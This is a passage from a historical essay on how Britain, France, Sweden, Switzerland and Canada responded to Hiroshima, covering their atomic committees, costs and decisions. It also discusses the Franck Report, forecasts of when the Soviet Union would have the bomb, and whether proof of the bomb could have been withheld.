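The scientists who had stayed in Britain preferred uranium-235 for a bomb, while those who had worked in America preferred plutonium, although they had little experience with the reactors that make it or the chemistry that extracts it. Plutonium was cheaper. For about £20 million, Britain could have a reactor and an extraction plant that would produce enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year. On 18 December 1945, the GEN 75 committee ordered the work to go ahead "with the highest urgency and importance", but it put off a second reactor because skilled labour and materials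 were scarce.

A little over four months after Hiroshima, ministers approved a plant whose planners measured its output in bombs, though the ministers had not formally decided to make any.

### How the Americans stopped sharing

Attlee still hoped for American help. In November 1945 he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, had signed a short memorandum promising "full and effective" cooperation on atomic energy. When the British asked for help with their plant, Truman refused, cabling in April 1946 that nobody had told him the memorandum was supposed to commit the United States to such help. If he had known, he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum." The text appears in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a New Zealand newspaper report.

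On 3 May Attlee explained the difficulty to ministers from the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth. The Australian foreign ministry's *Minutes of meeting of Prime Ministers* records him as saying that much of Britain's information came from American and Canadian sources, so Britain had to use it in agreement with those countries. Britain had not yet renegotiated the wartime agreement, and the Americans did not want a new bilateral deal to prejudice talks on atomic energy at the United Nations.

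The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, then ended technical cooperation by prohibiting the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. While Congress was debating the bill, the case for secrecy was strengthened by the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal and spied for the Soviet Union. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

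GEN 75 approved the reactor more than seven months before the McMahon Act, so the Act cannot be why Britain started its programme. But it did end the hope that Britain could rely on American help.

### "Whatever it costs"

By the autumn of 1946 the plutonium plan was in doubt. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, had taken charge of production in March and had heard that the American reactors at Hanford were in trouble. In May General Groves advised him not to build a reactor at all. Some British scientists now wanted a gaseous diffusion plant for uranium-235, which would cost another £30–40 million.

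GEN 75 discussed the diffusion plant on 25 October 1946. Dalton and Cripps opposed it because they thought the country could not afford it. Michael Perrin, one of Portal's deputies, later recalled that the committee was about to reject the plant because of its cost when Bevin arrived late. Bevin had just come from an argument with James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, and did not want any future foreign secretary to be treated the same way. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," he said, whatever the cost. The committee approved the plant.

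The official minutes do not contain Bevin's famous words. *The Nuclear Certificate* points out that they come from Perrin's interview in a BBC documentary broadcast in September 1982, almost 36 years after the meeting. The Cabinet Office wrote its minutes in a dry style and would probably have left out such a remark, so its absence proves little. Perrin may still have embellished the story. Writers link the remark to the decision of January 1947, but Bevin's remark concerned a single factory, at Capenhurst in Cheshire, which began producing highly enriched uranium only in 1954, too late for the first British bomb.

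### The decision of 8 January 1947

The chiefs of staff had already recommended in July 1946 that Britain acquire atomic weapons. The Cabinet's Defence Committee agreed, and in August the head of the air force formally requested a bomb. The chiefs estimated that they would need 200 by 1957, but nobody had yet received orders to design a British bomb.

William Penney was the obvious person to do it. He had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane. In January 1946 he became head of the government's armament research, but he spent March to October helping the Americans with their bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. After he returned, Portal asked him for a plan, which Penney had to type himself for security reasons.

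Portal put his proposal to ministers at the turn of the year. On 8 January 1947 Attlee took it to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once. Its six members included Bevin but neither Dalton nor Cripps. The British government's historians, in *What's the Context?* (2022), write that the spending ministers' absence was no coincidence. Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The committee agreed to develop the bomb and to put Penney in charge, though nobody told him until May.

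Roitto finds that officials took a British bomb for granted by the autumn of 1945, and disputes the usual view that Britain decided on it in 1947. Around the start of October 1945, the deputy chiefs of staff set up a subcommittee on atomic weapons and asked it which bombs or projectiles would best suit the new explosive. Churchill's words in the Commons the following month support Roitto. "This I take it is already agreed, we should make atomic bombs," he said, and nobody objected.

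The spending also supports him. By January 1947, British ministers had already approved most of the expensive part, the plants for fissile material.

| Date | What ministers approved | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Research establishment at Harwell | £1 million, plus £500,000 a year |
| December 1945 | One reactor and a plutonium extraction plant | About £20 million |
| October 1946 | Gaseous diffusion plant | £30–40 million |
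| January 1947 | Design and manufacture of bombs | No separate figure |

Construction plans worth £51–61 million therefore came before the formal decision. But if Perrin remembered correctly, ministers nearly rejected more than half of that total in October 1946. Officials may have taken the bomb for granted in 1945, but the ministers who controlled the budget were still arguing about the scale of the project a year later.

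### Why the formal decision took 17 months

For the first few months, Attlee and Bevin sought international control. Bevin told colleagues in October 1945 that Britain had "everything to gain and little to lose" by sharing the secret of the process with the Soviet Union, though he took a harder line within a week. A public order to build British bombs would have weakened the case for control and might have annoyed the Americans while Attlee was asking them for help. Attlee had much less American help to lose after April 1946, and almost none after August.

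Ministers also had no practical reason to hurry, because a bomb design is useless without plutonium, and the plutonium was years away. They could wait to authorise the design without delaying the first bomb, as long as work on the reactor continued. They needed a formal decision only when Portal was ready to set up a weapons section under Penney. The delay is therefore poor evidence that Hiroshima had failed to persuade them.

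### What the country could afford

Britain was nearly bankrupt. The war had destroyed about 250,000 homes, damaged 3 million more, and sunk a third of the merchant fleet. When the fighting ended, the United States cut off wartime supplies to Britain and replaced them with a loan of $3.75 billion. In early 1947, within weeks of the decision to build the bomb, factories stopped work because they had no coal.

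Attlee's government hid the cost of the bomb from Parliament, and when Churchill returned to office in 1951 he was amazed to find a concealed budget of £100 million. At the wartime exchange rate, this was about $400 million, a fifth of the figure Truman had announced for the American project and about a tenth of the American loan. The comparison is rough, because prices had risen since the war and Britain had not yet finished its first bomb. But it fits the earlier argument that a follower could spend much less than the leader by choosing plutonium and avoiding dead ends. The budget was still 20 times what the British had expected in 1941 to pay for a plant.

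The project officially had high priority, but it lacked the powers that Stalin gave his Special Committee. It was a civil project whose staff received ordinary Civil Service pay. Christopher Hinton, the engineer who built the plants, took the job at a salary far below what the chemical company ICI had offered him. The Air Ministry was so reluctant to give up the airfield at Harwell that Attlee had to step in.

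Dalton and Cripps objected to the cost, but the physicist Patrick Blackett opposed the bomb itself. He had served on the MAUD committee and sat on Anderson's advisory committee, so he knew that a bomb could be built. In a paper to GEN 75 he argued that Britain should not acquire one. The Foreign Office called his ideas "dangerous and misleading rubbish" and complained that he treated the Soviet Union as peaceful and the United States as a likely aggressor. His critics had reason to doubt his view of Stalin, but that did not settle whether a bankrupt country should spend its scarcest materials on a bomb. Dalton and Cripps, who had pressed that question, were not at the meeting on 8 January.

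### What the bomb was worth to Britain

Historians usually explain Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb by its concern for national status, distrust of the Americans or fear of the Soviet Union. All three reasons concern the value of having a bomb rather than the chance of succeeding in making one.

The evidence that Britain wanted the bomb for status is strong but comes mostly from Bevin. He told the Commons in May 1947 that the government did not accept that Britain had ceased to be a great power. Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, thought the decision came from a general feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon, rather than from an immediate military threat. On her account, British leaders would have wanted the bomb as soon as anyone had it.

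Attlee gave a different reason in 1961. He said that before NATO existed the United States might have returned to isolation, and that he could not risk British security in the meantime. In January 1947 NATO was more than two years away, and American conduct over the previous year had given him good reason to worry. His account may be tidier than his thinking at the time. The British had wanted their own bomb since 1943, when the two countries were working closely together, so distrust of the Americans probably did more to keep the project going than to start it.

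British estimates put the Soviet threat further off. In December 1945 the chiefs of staff thought the Soviet Union could be making 50 bombs a year by 1953. Tizard's revised report of July 1946 estimated that between 30 and 120 Soviet bombs, accurately delivered, would make Britain collapse without an invasion. At the rate the chiefs expected, one year's Soviet production might be enough. It would take several hundred British and American bombs to do the same to the Soviet Union, so the 200 bombs the chiefs wanted could not have won such a war on their own, though they might have deterred one.

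Hiroshima made all these arguments more urgent by showing ministers what an atomic bomb did to a city. Tizard's committee used studies of the two Japanese cities to estimate that one bomb on a British city would kill 25,000 people and leave 175,000 permanently homeless. The experts could now replace their forecasts with figures from the actual destruction. Attlee learned of the destruction at almost the same time as he learned that such a weapon existed, so nobody can separate the effects of the two on him.

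Proof that a bomb could be built probably mattered less in Britain than in the Soviet Union, because British officials already believed it was possible and had begun planning. They could have told the new ministers privately about the American success even if the United States had never used the bomb. Without Hiroshima, the British programme might have been slower or smaller, but it would probably still have gone ahead in some form.

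Britain's greater knowledge did not make it faster either. In December 1945 the chiefs of staff expected Britain and Canada together to be making 60 bombs a year by 1950, three years before the Soviet Union reached 50. But the first of two plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, started up in October 1950, more than a year after the first Soviet test. Penney's team exploded Britain's first bomb aboard a frigate off the Monte Bello Islands, in Australia, on 3 October 1952, a month before the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had stolen much of its information and had been even more badly damaged by the war than Britain, but Stalin had put far more people to work on the bomb.

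## France, Sweden and Switzerland: the same news with slower results or none

On 11 July 1944, almost thirteen months before Hiroshima, the French chemist Jules Guéron told General Charles de Gaulle that the United States would almost certainly have an extremely powerful new weapon within a year. De Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, was visiting Ottawa. Guéron worked in Montreal on the joint atomic project, and its secrecy rules forbade him to tell anyone. Some of the French scientists there disliked de Gaulle's constant opposition to the United States and thought he might reconsider if he knew how strong it was about to become.

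The story comes mainly from the scientists' own recollections, which flatter them, but it is believable. Their forecast was good, as the Americans tested their first bomb a year and five days later. If the story is right, de Gaulle heard about the bomb more than a year before Attlee learned that it was nearly ready.

France had no atomic energy organisation until October 1945. De Gaulle may not have believed Guéron's warning, but he could not have done much in any case. German troops held Paris in July 1944, and his government then had to fight the rest of the war with ruined railways and ports. The delay is therefore poor evidence that a private warning has less effect than a public explosion.

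French physicists had less to learn from Hiroshima than almost anyone outside the joint project. In May 1939 the Paris team of Nobel laureate Frédéric Joliot-Curie filed three secret patents, one of which covered using an explosive chain reaction in weapons. According to *5 février 1956 la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*, an article on the French defence site Theatrum Belli, a secret mission brought the world's entire stock of heavy water out of Norway in February 1940. When France fell that June, Raoul Dautry, the armaments minister, sent Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski to London with 26 cans of the heavy water.

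Several of these scientists went on to Canada. One of their colleagues, Bertrand Goldschmidt, worked on plutonium in the United States with Glenn Seaborg, whose team had discovered it, and returned to Canada with what he had learned and a few micrograms of the element. Historians used to attribute this to luck. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys* reports on a thesis that credits Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission. France ended the war with a few people who knew some of the hardest chemistry in the project.

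### Ten weeks to found an institution

Jean Toutée, a member of the Council of State, which advises the French government on law, drafted the text that created France's atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). According to the CEA's own *Pioniere von gestern, Wegbereiter von morgen*, de Gaulle received the draft on 14 October 1945 and the government approved it four days later, ten weeks after Hiroshima.

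De Gaulle signed the final version of the *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945) on 30 October. In its preamble, published in the Journal officiel de la République française, ministers wrote that pressing national and international needs obliged France to hold its place in atomic research. They mentioned neither the American bomb nor any enemy.

The head of the government was to chair the CEA's committee. Joliot-Curie became high commissioner, in charge of science, and Dautry became administrator general, in charge of money and management. The other members were three atomic scientists and the chairman of the committee that coordinated defence research. The government exempted the CEA from the usual financial controls on public bodies and let it keep its accounts like a business, partly on the model of the nationalised Renault car factories. Ministers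 called this freedom quite exceptional in French public law and wrote that nobody could cite it as a precedent.

Stalin had freed his Special Committee from ordinary financial rules two months earlier, but he had also given it almost unlimited resources. The CEA's first grant was 500 million francs, about $10 million at the official exchange rate. That was half of one percent of the sum Truman had announced, and the grant was worth only about $4 million after France devalued the franc that December. The British government had just promised about the same amount for the buildings at Harwell.

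Writers disagree about whether the CEA had a military purpose from the start. Reflets de la Physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* holds that the 1945 text did not specify whether the research was civil or military. Yet the text's first article directed the CEA to pursue the use of atomic energy in science, industry and "la défense nationale", and the ministers for the army, navy and air force all signed it. Both readings are partly right, because the CEA had permission to work on weapons but nobody had ordered it to build one.

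Coutrot's *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (1981) contrasts the quick decision to create the commission (CEA) with the slow compromises by which French democracies usually modernised. Later governments across the political spectrum agreed to keep the CEA going, partly because it committed them to so little. Supporters of a bomb, supporters of cheap electricity and people who only wanted French science to recover could all vote for the same budget.

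### Why the bomb took until 1960

The CEA began with a few tons of uranium compounds left over from before the war and no working mine. It could not ask the British or Americans for help, because both guarded what they knew, and from August 1946 the McMahon Act closed off American information even to Britain. The CEA would have to rediscover much that others already knew, so the French government paid for research across several sciences at once.

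Kowarski had meanwhile built a small heavy-water reactor in Canada, which started up on 5 September 1945. He then led construction of France's first reactor, Zoé, in a fort outside Paris. It achieved a chain reaction on 15 December 1948, a little over three years after de Gaulle signed the ordinance. Zoé was a research reactor and made only tiny amounts of plutonium. At about the same time, prospectors found France's first rich uranium deposit, in the Limousin.

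The Soviet Union took two years and eight months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, and France took eleven years and two months. Materials and secrecy account for some of the difference, but for the first several years no French government was trying to build a bomb. In June 1946 the French delegate told the United Nations that his country's atomic research had purely peaceful aims.

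Joliot-Curie insisted on those aims. He was a member of the Communist Party, and as the Cold War deepened, his refusal to work on weapons became a political problem. In April 1950 he told a party congress that progressive scientists would never contribute to a war against the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Georges Bidault dismissed him later that month. Francis Perrin, who succeeded Joliot-Curie as high commissioner, had published the first estimate of a critical mass in 1939 and did not want a French bomb either.

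As in Britain, French ministers funded the production of fissile material before they decided what to use it for. In July 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan, promoted by the junior minister Félix Gaillard, to build reactors at Marcoule in southern France that would produce large amounts of plutonium. The plan cost roughly 40 billion francs, a little over $100 million. Gaillard could defend it on civil grounds, since engineers expected plutonium to fuel later power stations, but the deputies voted down a Communist amendment that would have forbidden using the plutonium in weapons.

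The French decision to build a bomb came in stages. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France held a meeting on 26 December 1954, and the CEA then set up a secret weapons office, though he later maintained that he had authorised only preparatory studies. His successor, Edgar Faure, said publicly in April 1955 that France would not work on nuclear weapons, but the next month his ministers agreed to pay for some of that work from the defence budget. In November 1956 the defence ministry and the CEA agreed on a programme leading to a test. On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, now prime minister, ordered preparations for an explosion in the first three months of 1960, and de Gaulle kept to that timetable when he returned to power in June.

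France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Billaud and Journé, whose history of the French hydrogen bomb draws on Billaud's part in the work, give the yield as 65 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They write that the scientists in the CEA's military department had no doubt that a hydrogen bomb would come next.

French leaders had been nearly certain since 1945 that an atomic bomb could explode (p in the earlier model was close to 1), but from 1954 their reasons for wanting one grew stronger (V rose). In the spring of 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina after the United States declined to save the garrison with air strikes, and later that year France's allies agreed to rearm West Germany. In November 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt while the Soviet Union hinted at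 rocket attacks on both countries.

Once their governments had committed to producing plutonium, France was about as fast as Britain. Britain tested its bomb six years and ten months after approving its first plutonium reactor, and France seven years and seven months after the July 1952 vote to make plutonium on a large scale. Most of the gap between the two countries' first tests therefore arose before that vote.

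### Sweden came close and stopped

The Swedish government had a hint of the American atomic bomb project before August 1945. In the last phase of the war, the Americans took an interest in the uranium in Swedish alum shale, some of it at Kvarntorp in the province of Närke. *Den svenska atombomben* (2022), a study by AEF, a Swedish society for the history of electronics, counts this interest among the indications of the project.

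The Swedish military wanted to know more almost at once. The National Interest dates the first request for an account of the American weapon to mid-August 1945, and says it involved the National Defence Research Establishment (FOA, by its Swedish initials). An official Atomic Committee followed in November.

In 1948 the FOA adopted a plan called "the Swedish line". Engineers would use Swedish uranium in Swedish heavy-water reactors and extract the plutonium without foreign help. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) describes how secrecy, poor ore and the lack of American information forced the scientists to start from scratch, slowly and at great expense. They could not afford a separate military programme, so they tied the weapon to the civil reactors. Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (2002), written for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, examines this link over the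 period 1947 to 1972. Sweden's first reactor started up in 1954, almost six years after France's.

Sweden had a stronger case for its own bomb than many countries. It faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic and belonged to no alliance, while Norway and Denmark could look to the United States for protection. Senior officers campaigned openly for the weapon in the 1950s. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's Social Democrats were split, and for years he avoided a final decision and let the research continue.

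This delay was useful to everyone while the plutonium was still years away, but it also gave opponents time to organise. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. Sweden signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on 19 August that year, promising not to acquire any (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*).

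Jonter gives several reasons. Public opposition had grown, the United States had discouraged the Swedes from building a bomb, and more countries accepted that nuclear weapons should not spread. The same reactors also no longer suited both civil and military goals. Reactors that burned domestic uranium kept the weapons option open, but electricity companies could get cheaper fuel and reactor technology from the United States if they accepted a ban on military use.

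*Atomic Bombast*, a study by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, puts more weight on domestic politics. Swedish leaders had praised disarmament and neutrality for so long, at home and abroad, that many voters came to see a Swedish bomb as a betrayal, and the leaders feared the political consequences. This explanation is broadly compatible with Jonter's. Neither account describes anyone in Sweden concluding that the bomb was technically out of reach.

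### Switzerland and the price of 50 bombs

On 15 August 1945, nine days after Hiroshima, Colonel Hans Frick wrote to Karl Kobelt, the Swiss defence minister, to ask for an immediate study of whether Switzerland could use atomic weapons in its own defence. Cerutti, in *Neutralité et sécurité*, treats this letter as the start of the Swiss project. Kobelt spent September and October recruiting professors, and on 5 November they held the first meeting of a Study Commission for Atomic Energy under Paul Scherrer, a physicist in Zurich. The professors did most of the talking, and the army's representatives were somewhat astonished to learn how much money would be needed.

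Historians disagree about what Kobelt wanted from the commission. The Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) quotes an order of 5 February 1946 to work toward a Swiss bomb. But the version of that day's secret guidelines published by the Swiss diplomatic documents project, *Richtlinien für die Arbeiten der SKA auf militärischem Gebiet*, contains no such order. In it, Kobelt first asked the scientists to find out where the world's uranium was, what other countries could produce and how they used it. He then asked how thick a bunker's roof needed to be, how far from an explosion people would die, and whether anyone could set off an approaching bomb early. Only the third point of the guidelines concerned Swiss weapons, and its one example was atomic power for rockets.

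Kobelt assured parliament in 1946 that no atomic armament was planned. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, an official history for the Swiss government, calls this "a rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions, which suggests that they went further than the published guidelines. Scherrer's papers might have settled the question, but he left orders for his secretary to destroy them when he died.

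In an interview with Laukenmann (2023), Scherrer's biographer Monika Gisler argued that the commission's task was to examine whether a bomb was feasible, and that it did so only on paper. The scientists soon concluded that building one was beyond a small country. If she is right, the Americans had proved that a bomb could be built, but Scherrer and his colleagues still had to judge whether Switzerland could build one. Officers and politicians held on to the idea much longer than the physicists did.

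The first obstacle was uranium, which Scherrer searched for in Switzerland without success. In April 1946 a member of the commission asked King Leopold III of Belgium, then living in Geneva, to help obtain some from the Belgian Congo. The government tried to get uranium from China in 1947 and later from South Africa. In September 1954 it signed a contract with Belgium for 10 tonnes, with British and American approval. About half went to the army. By Ord's figures, the Americans used about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium-235 bomb and about 500 tonnes in their plutonium programme, so the army's share was enough for little beyond research.

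The project revived in the late 1950s because officers feared a Soviet attack. In May 1958 an eight-member commission reported to the government that a Switzerland without atomic weapons would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe. Its legal expert, Rudolf Bindschedler, added that a neutral state might even have a duty to acquire them if nothing else could protect its territory. On 11 July the government publicly declared that the army should have the most effective weapons, including atomic ones. Cerutti finds that ministers made the declaration largely to silence a growing anti-nuclear movement, without considering how it would sound abroad. In Moscow the Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan told the Swiss ambassador that the declaration was the end of Swiss neutrality.

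The Swiss government had decided only to keep studying nuclear weapons. In October 1958 Bindschedler told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire them only if the three nuclear powers could no longer keep their monopoly. France ended that monopoly sixteen months later. Swiss ministers still did not order a bomb, and said in June 1960 that they could neither buy nor make one for the time being.

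In April 1962 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on atomic weapons by 537,138 votes to 286,895. A second proposal, to require a referendum before the army could acquire such weapons, also failed.

In November 1963 the Swiss army's planners estimated that a programme based on enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs (about $165 million) over 35 years, and one based on plutonium 2,100 million over 27 years. The uranium programme would have cost less than the 871 million francs the government had already budgeted for 100 Mirage fighters, so if the planners were right, Switzerland could afford to try. In May 1964 the planners set a first requirement of 50 aircraft bombs.

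Few members of parliament were likely to trust the planners by then. On 24 April 1964 the government asked for another 576 million francs for its Mirage aircraft, which raised their price by two thirds and led to the first parliamentary investigation of its kind in modern Swiss history. The same day, the chief of the general staff requested 20 million francs for three years of uranium prospecting and weapons research. In June he received only enough money for one expert's salary. Parliament cut the number of Mirages to 57, and the chief of the general staff and the commander of the air force lost their jobs.

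The Mirage affair made estimates of the bomb's cost harder to believe. A Swiss finance minister could not tell from Truman's figure of $2 billion what his own officers would end up spending. New estimates in 1968 put the cost of 400 warheads at 100 to 175 million francs a year for 15 years. The finance department then refused to provide even 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 27 November 1969 and ratified it in 1977. A small committee kept the option of building a bomb open on paper, with a budget of 67,949.30 francs for 1970–72, until the government dissolved the committee at the end of 1988. Its members had discussed how to buy and store natural uranium. Apparently none of them remembered that the state already had five and a half tons of it in a powder factory at Wimmis, although a Swiss magazine had reported this in 1958.

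### Canada had the means

Canada could have built a bomb sooner than France, Sweden or Switzerland. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* lists Canada's main wartime contributions as uranium, plutonium research and scientists. The reactor Kowarski built at Chalk River, the first to operate outside the United States, started up a month after Hiroshima.

In December 1945 C. D. Howe, the minister responsible, told parliament that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs. Canadian leaders knew better than almost anyone that the bomb worked, but this made no difference to their decision. Canada had little to gain from its own bomb, because the United States could hardly let anyone attack Canada. For about two decades after the war Canada sold uranium to the United States for military use, and from 1963 Canadian forces operated American nuclear weapons under joint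 control.

### Was the proof enough?

Between 29 October and the end of November 1945, Attlee announced Harwell, de Gaulle founded the CEA, and Sweden and Switzerland each set up an official atomic committee. The four governments had different enemies, alliances and resources, so local events can hardly explain why they all took similar steps within about five weeks. But their later decisions differed.

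| State | First official step after Hiroshima | Decision to build a bomb | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Special Committee, August 1945 | August 1945 at the latest | August 1949 |
| Britain | GEN 75, August 1945 | January 1947, after approving the plants | October 1952 |
| France | CEA, October 1945 | In stages, 1954–58 | February 1960 |
| Sweden | Atomic Committee, November 1945 | Never taken | None |
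| Switzerland | Study commission, November 1945 | Never taken | None |
| Canada | Reactor started up, September 1945 | Declined, December 1945 | None |

These six countries organised research soon after Hiroshima proved that a bomb could be built, but only those whose leaders wanted one and could pay for it went on to build one. Research cost much less than the factories needed to make a bomb, so even a government with little use for a bomb had reason to find out more.

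The burst of research in the autumn of 1945 was only partly about weapons. People also took the bomb as proof that atomic power was near. A Zurich newspaper imagined engines the size of a lady's handbag driving huge ships across the ocean, and Scherrer had to explain that a reactor was only a kind of stove, and a very large one. Countries short of coal would probably have founded atomic institutes for electricity alone. Two of the three main tasks in Kobelt's published guidelines were to follow foreign programmes and to protect the Swiss from foreign bombs, so he was responding to the threat of such bombs as well as to the proof that they could be built.

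Six countries are too few to show which condition mattered most. Sweden and Switzerland were both small, neutral and short of good uranium, and nobody can say which of these would have been enough to stop them. They also made their choices in the 1960s, after several more countries had tested bombs and under American pressure that did not exist in 1945. A larger sample would have to include China, which tested a bomb in 1964, and the many states that heard the same news and never appointed a committee.

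The six countries are also a lopsided sample. In all three that built a bomb, some of the leading physicists had believed since at least 1942 that one was possible. The news from Hiroshima was probably a greater surprise in Sweden and Switzerland, and neither built one. So none of the six is a clear case of a country that doubted a bomb was possible, learned from Hiroshima that it was, and built one for that reason.

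## Whether the proof could have been kept back

Some of the scientists who built the bomb thought the United States could hide the fact that it worked. Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemistry division of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, set out their argument in the University of Chicago Magazine about three months after Hiroshima. If the Americans never exploded a bomb, even as an experiment, nobody would know whether it worked. Other countries might assume that the project had failed and not try to build a bomb themselves. These scientists also thought that the United States could beat Japan without the bomb.

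Hogness also gave the arguments against keeping the bomb secret and unused. He said the secret would get out anyway, the government had to account for $2 billion, and in a democracy it needed public support to pay for further work. Many Americans might also die if the bomb went unused. He thought the plan impractical, and few of his colleagues wanted it. In July 1945 the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists, and only three chose that option.

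The plan had another weakness, which Hogness did not mention. To make failure believable, the United States would have had to close Oak Ridge and Hanford, because foreign governments would have concluded that factories still running after the war made something useful. But closing them would have meant giving up the arsenal on which the country was trying to keep a monopoly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of danger an information hazard, which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea creates the risk even without detailed data, because a capable developer can work out the rest. Bostrom's examples include the idea of using fission in a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating such a bomb can encourage others to copy it.

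He would therefore count a bare feasibility proof as an idea hazard, though it fits his definition only loosely. The idea was old by 1945. Ord notes that the New York Times had printed an article on large fission explosions in April 1939. Hiroshima showed that this familiar idea was correct. A government can keep an idea secret by telling nobody, but to keep a success secret it also has to hide the factories, the staff and the explosion.

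### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard and their chairman, the physicist James Franck, signed a secret report on what the bomb would do to world politics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. British scientists already knew nearly everything, French scientists could catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. After the war the Americans who knew the secrets would scatter to universities. Buying up the world's uranium would not help either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some.

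The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

The Franck Report proposed that the Americans demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. Such a demonstration would have proved to every government, as Hiroshima did, that an atomic bomb could be built. It would have seemed less threatening, because the Americans could have said that they had the weapon and had chosen not to use it.

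But Franck and colleagues recommended the demonstration only if international control looked achievable. If it did not, they thought the United States should put off even a demonstration as long as possible. Other countries would then enter the race reluctantly, relying on guesswork "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work.'" Meanwhile the Americans could learn to make fissile material from the common isotopes of uranium and thorium, which Franck and colleagues expected to yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years.

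The Franck Report described two dangers in waiting to reveal the bomb. Congress might not pay for a weapon it had never seen, and enough might leak out to start other countries building their own while the American programme stood still. The report also warned that rivals who noticed continued secret work would become more distrustful.

Franck and colleagues also wrote that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years despite every attempt at concealment. This is compatible with their argument for delay. Soviet scientists might be able to build a bomb before their government was willing to pay for the factories, and keeping back the proof could delay only the government's decision.

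The report was meant for the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials Stimson had formed in May to advise on the bomb. The committee's own panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, took the opposite view. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China before the attack that American work on atomic weapons had made considerable progress. This would have been a strong official hint that a bomb was possible. Gosling records that the committee sided with its panel on 21 June.

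### Forecasts of the American lead

The value of hiding the proof depended partly on how long the American monopoly would last without it being hidden. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime scientific research, and his colleague James Conant had written to Stimson about this in September 1944. Historians trace their memorandum to worry about President Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that Britain and America could keep a monopoly after the war, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, reports that Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years.

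On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay alone in it indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Most people at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May agreed that the monopoly would not last long. According to OSTI, a later meeting with industrialists confirmed the members' view that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities.

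General Groves, who attended the committee's meetings, expected a much longer lead. As the war was ending, he predicted 20 years, according to War on the Rocks, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces how Groves's estimate changed that autumn and compares it with the forecasts of physicists and intelligence officers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

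| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Year the bomb was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 3–10 years (production facilities) | 1948–55 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years after a demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 10 years | 1955 |
| Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
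| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15–20 years | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Franck and colleagues came closest. Counted from Hiroshima, the upper end of their range was wrong by less than a month. Bush and Conant were about a year too early.

Groves had better information than the other forecasters, but some of it misled him. He knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, a secret most of the others had never heard. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and thought that a ruined economy could not build a nuclear industry. Gordin points out that the shortages Groves predicted did slow the Soviet project. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to take resources from the civilian economy to pay for a bomb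 and to strip factories from Eastern Europe. Groves also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, yet he seems to have left it out of his forecast.

Later forecasters had little evidence. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how the United States dismantled much of its atomic intelligence organisation after the war and then guessed at Soviet progress from American and German experience. Gordin adds that people forecast "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from that year, though some meant a first Soviet test and others a stockpile or a bomber force.

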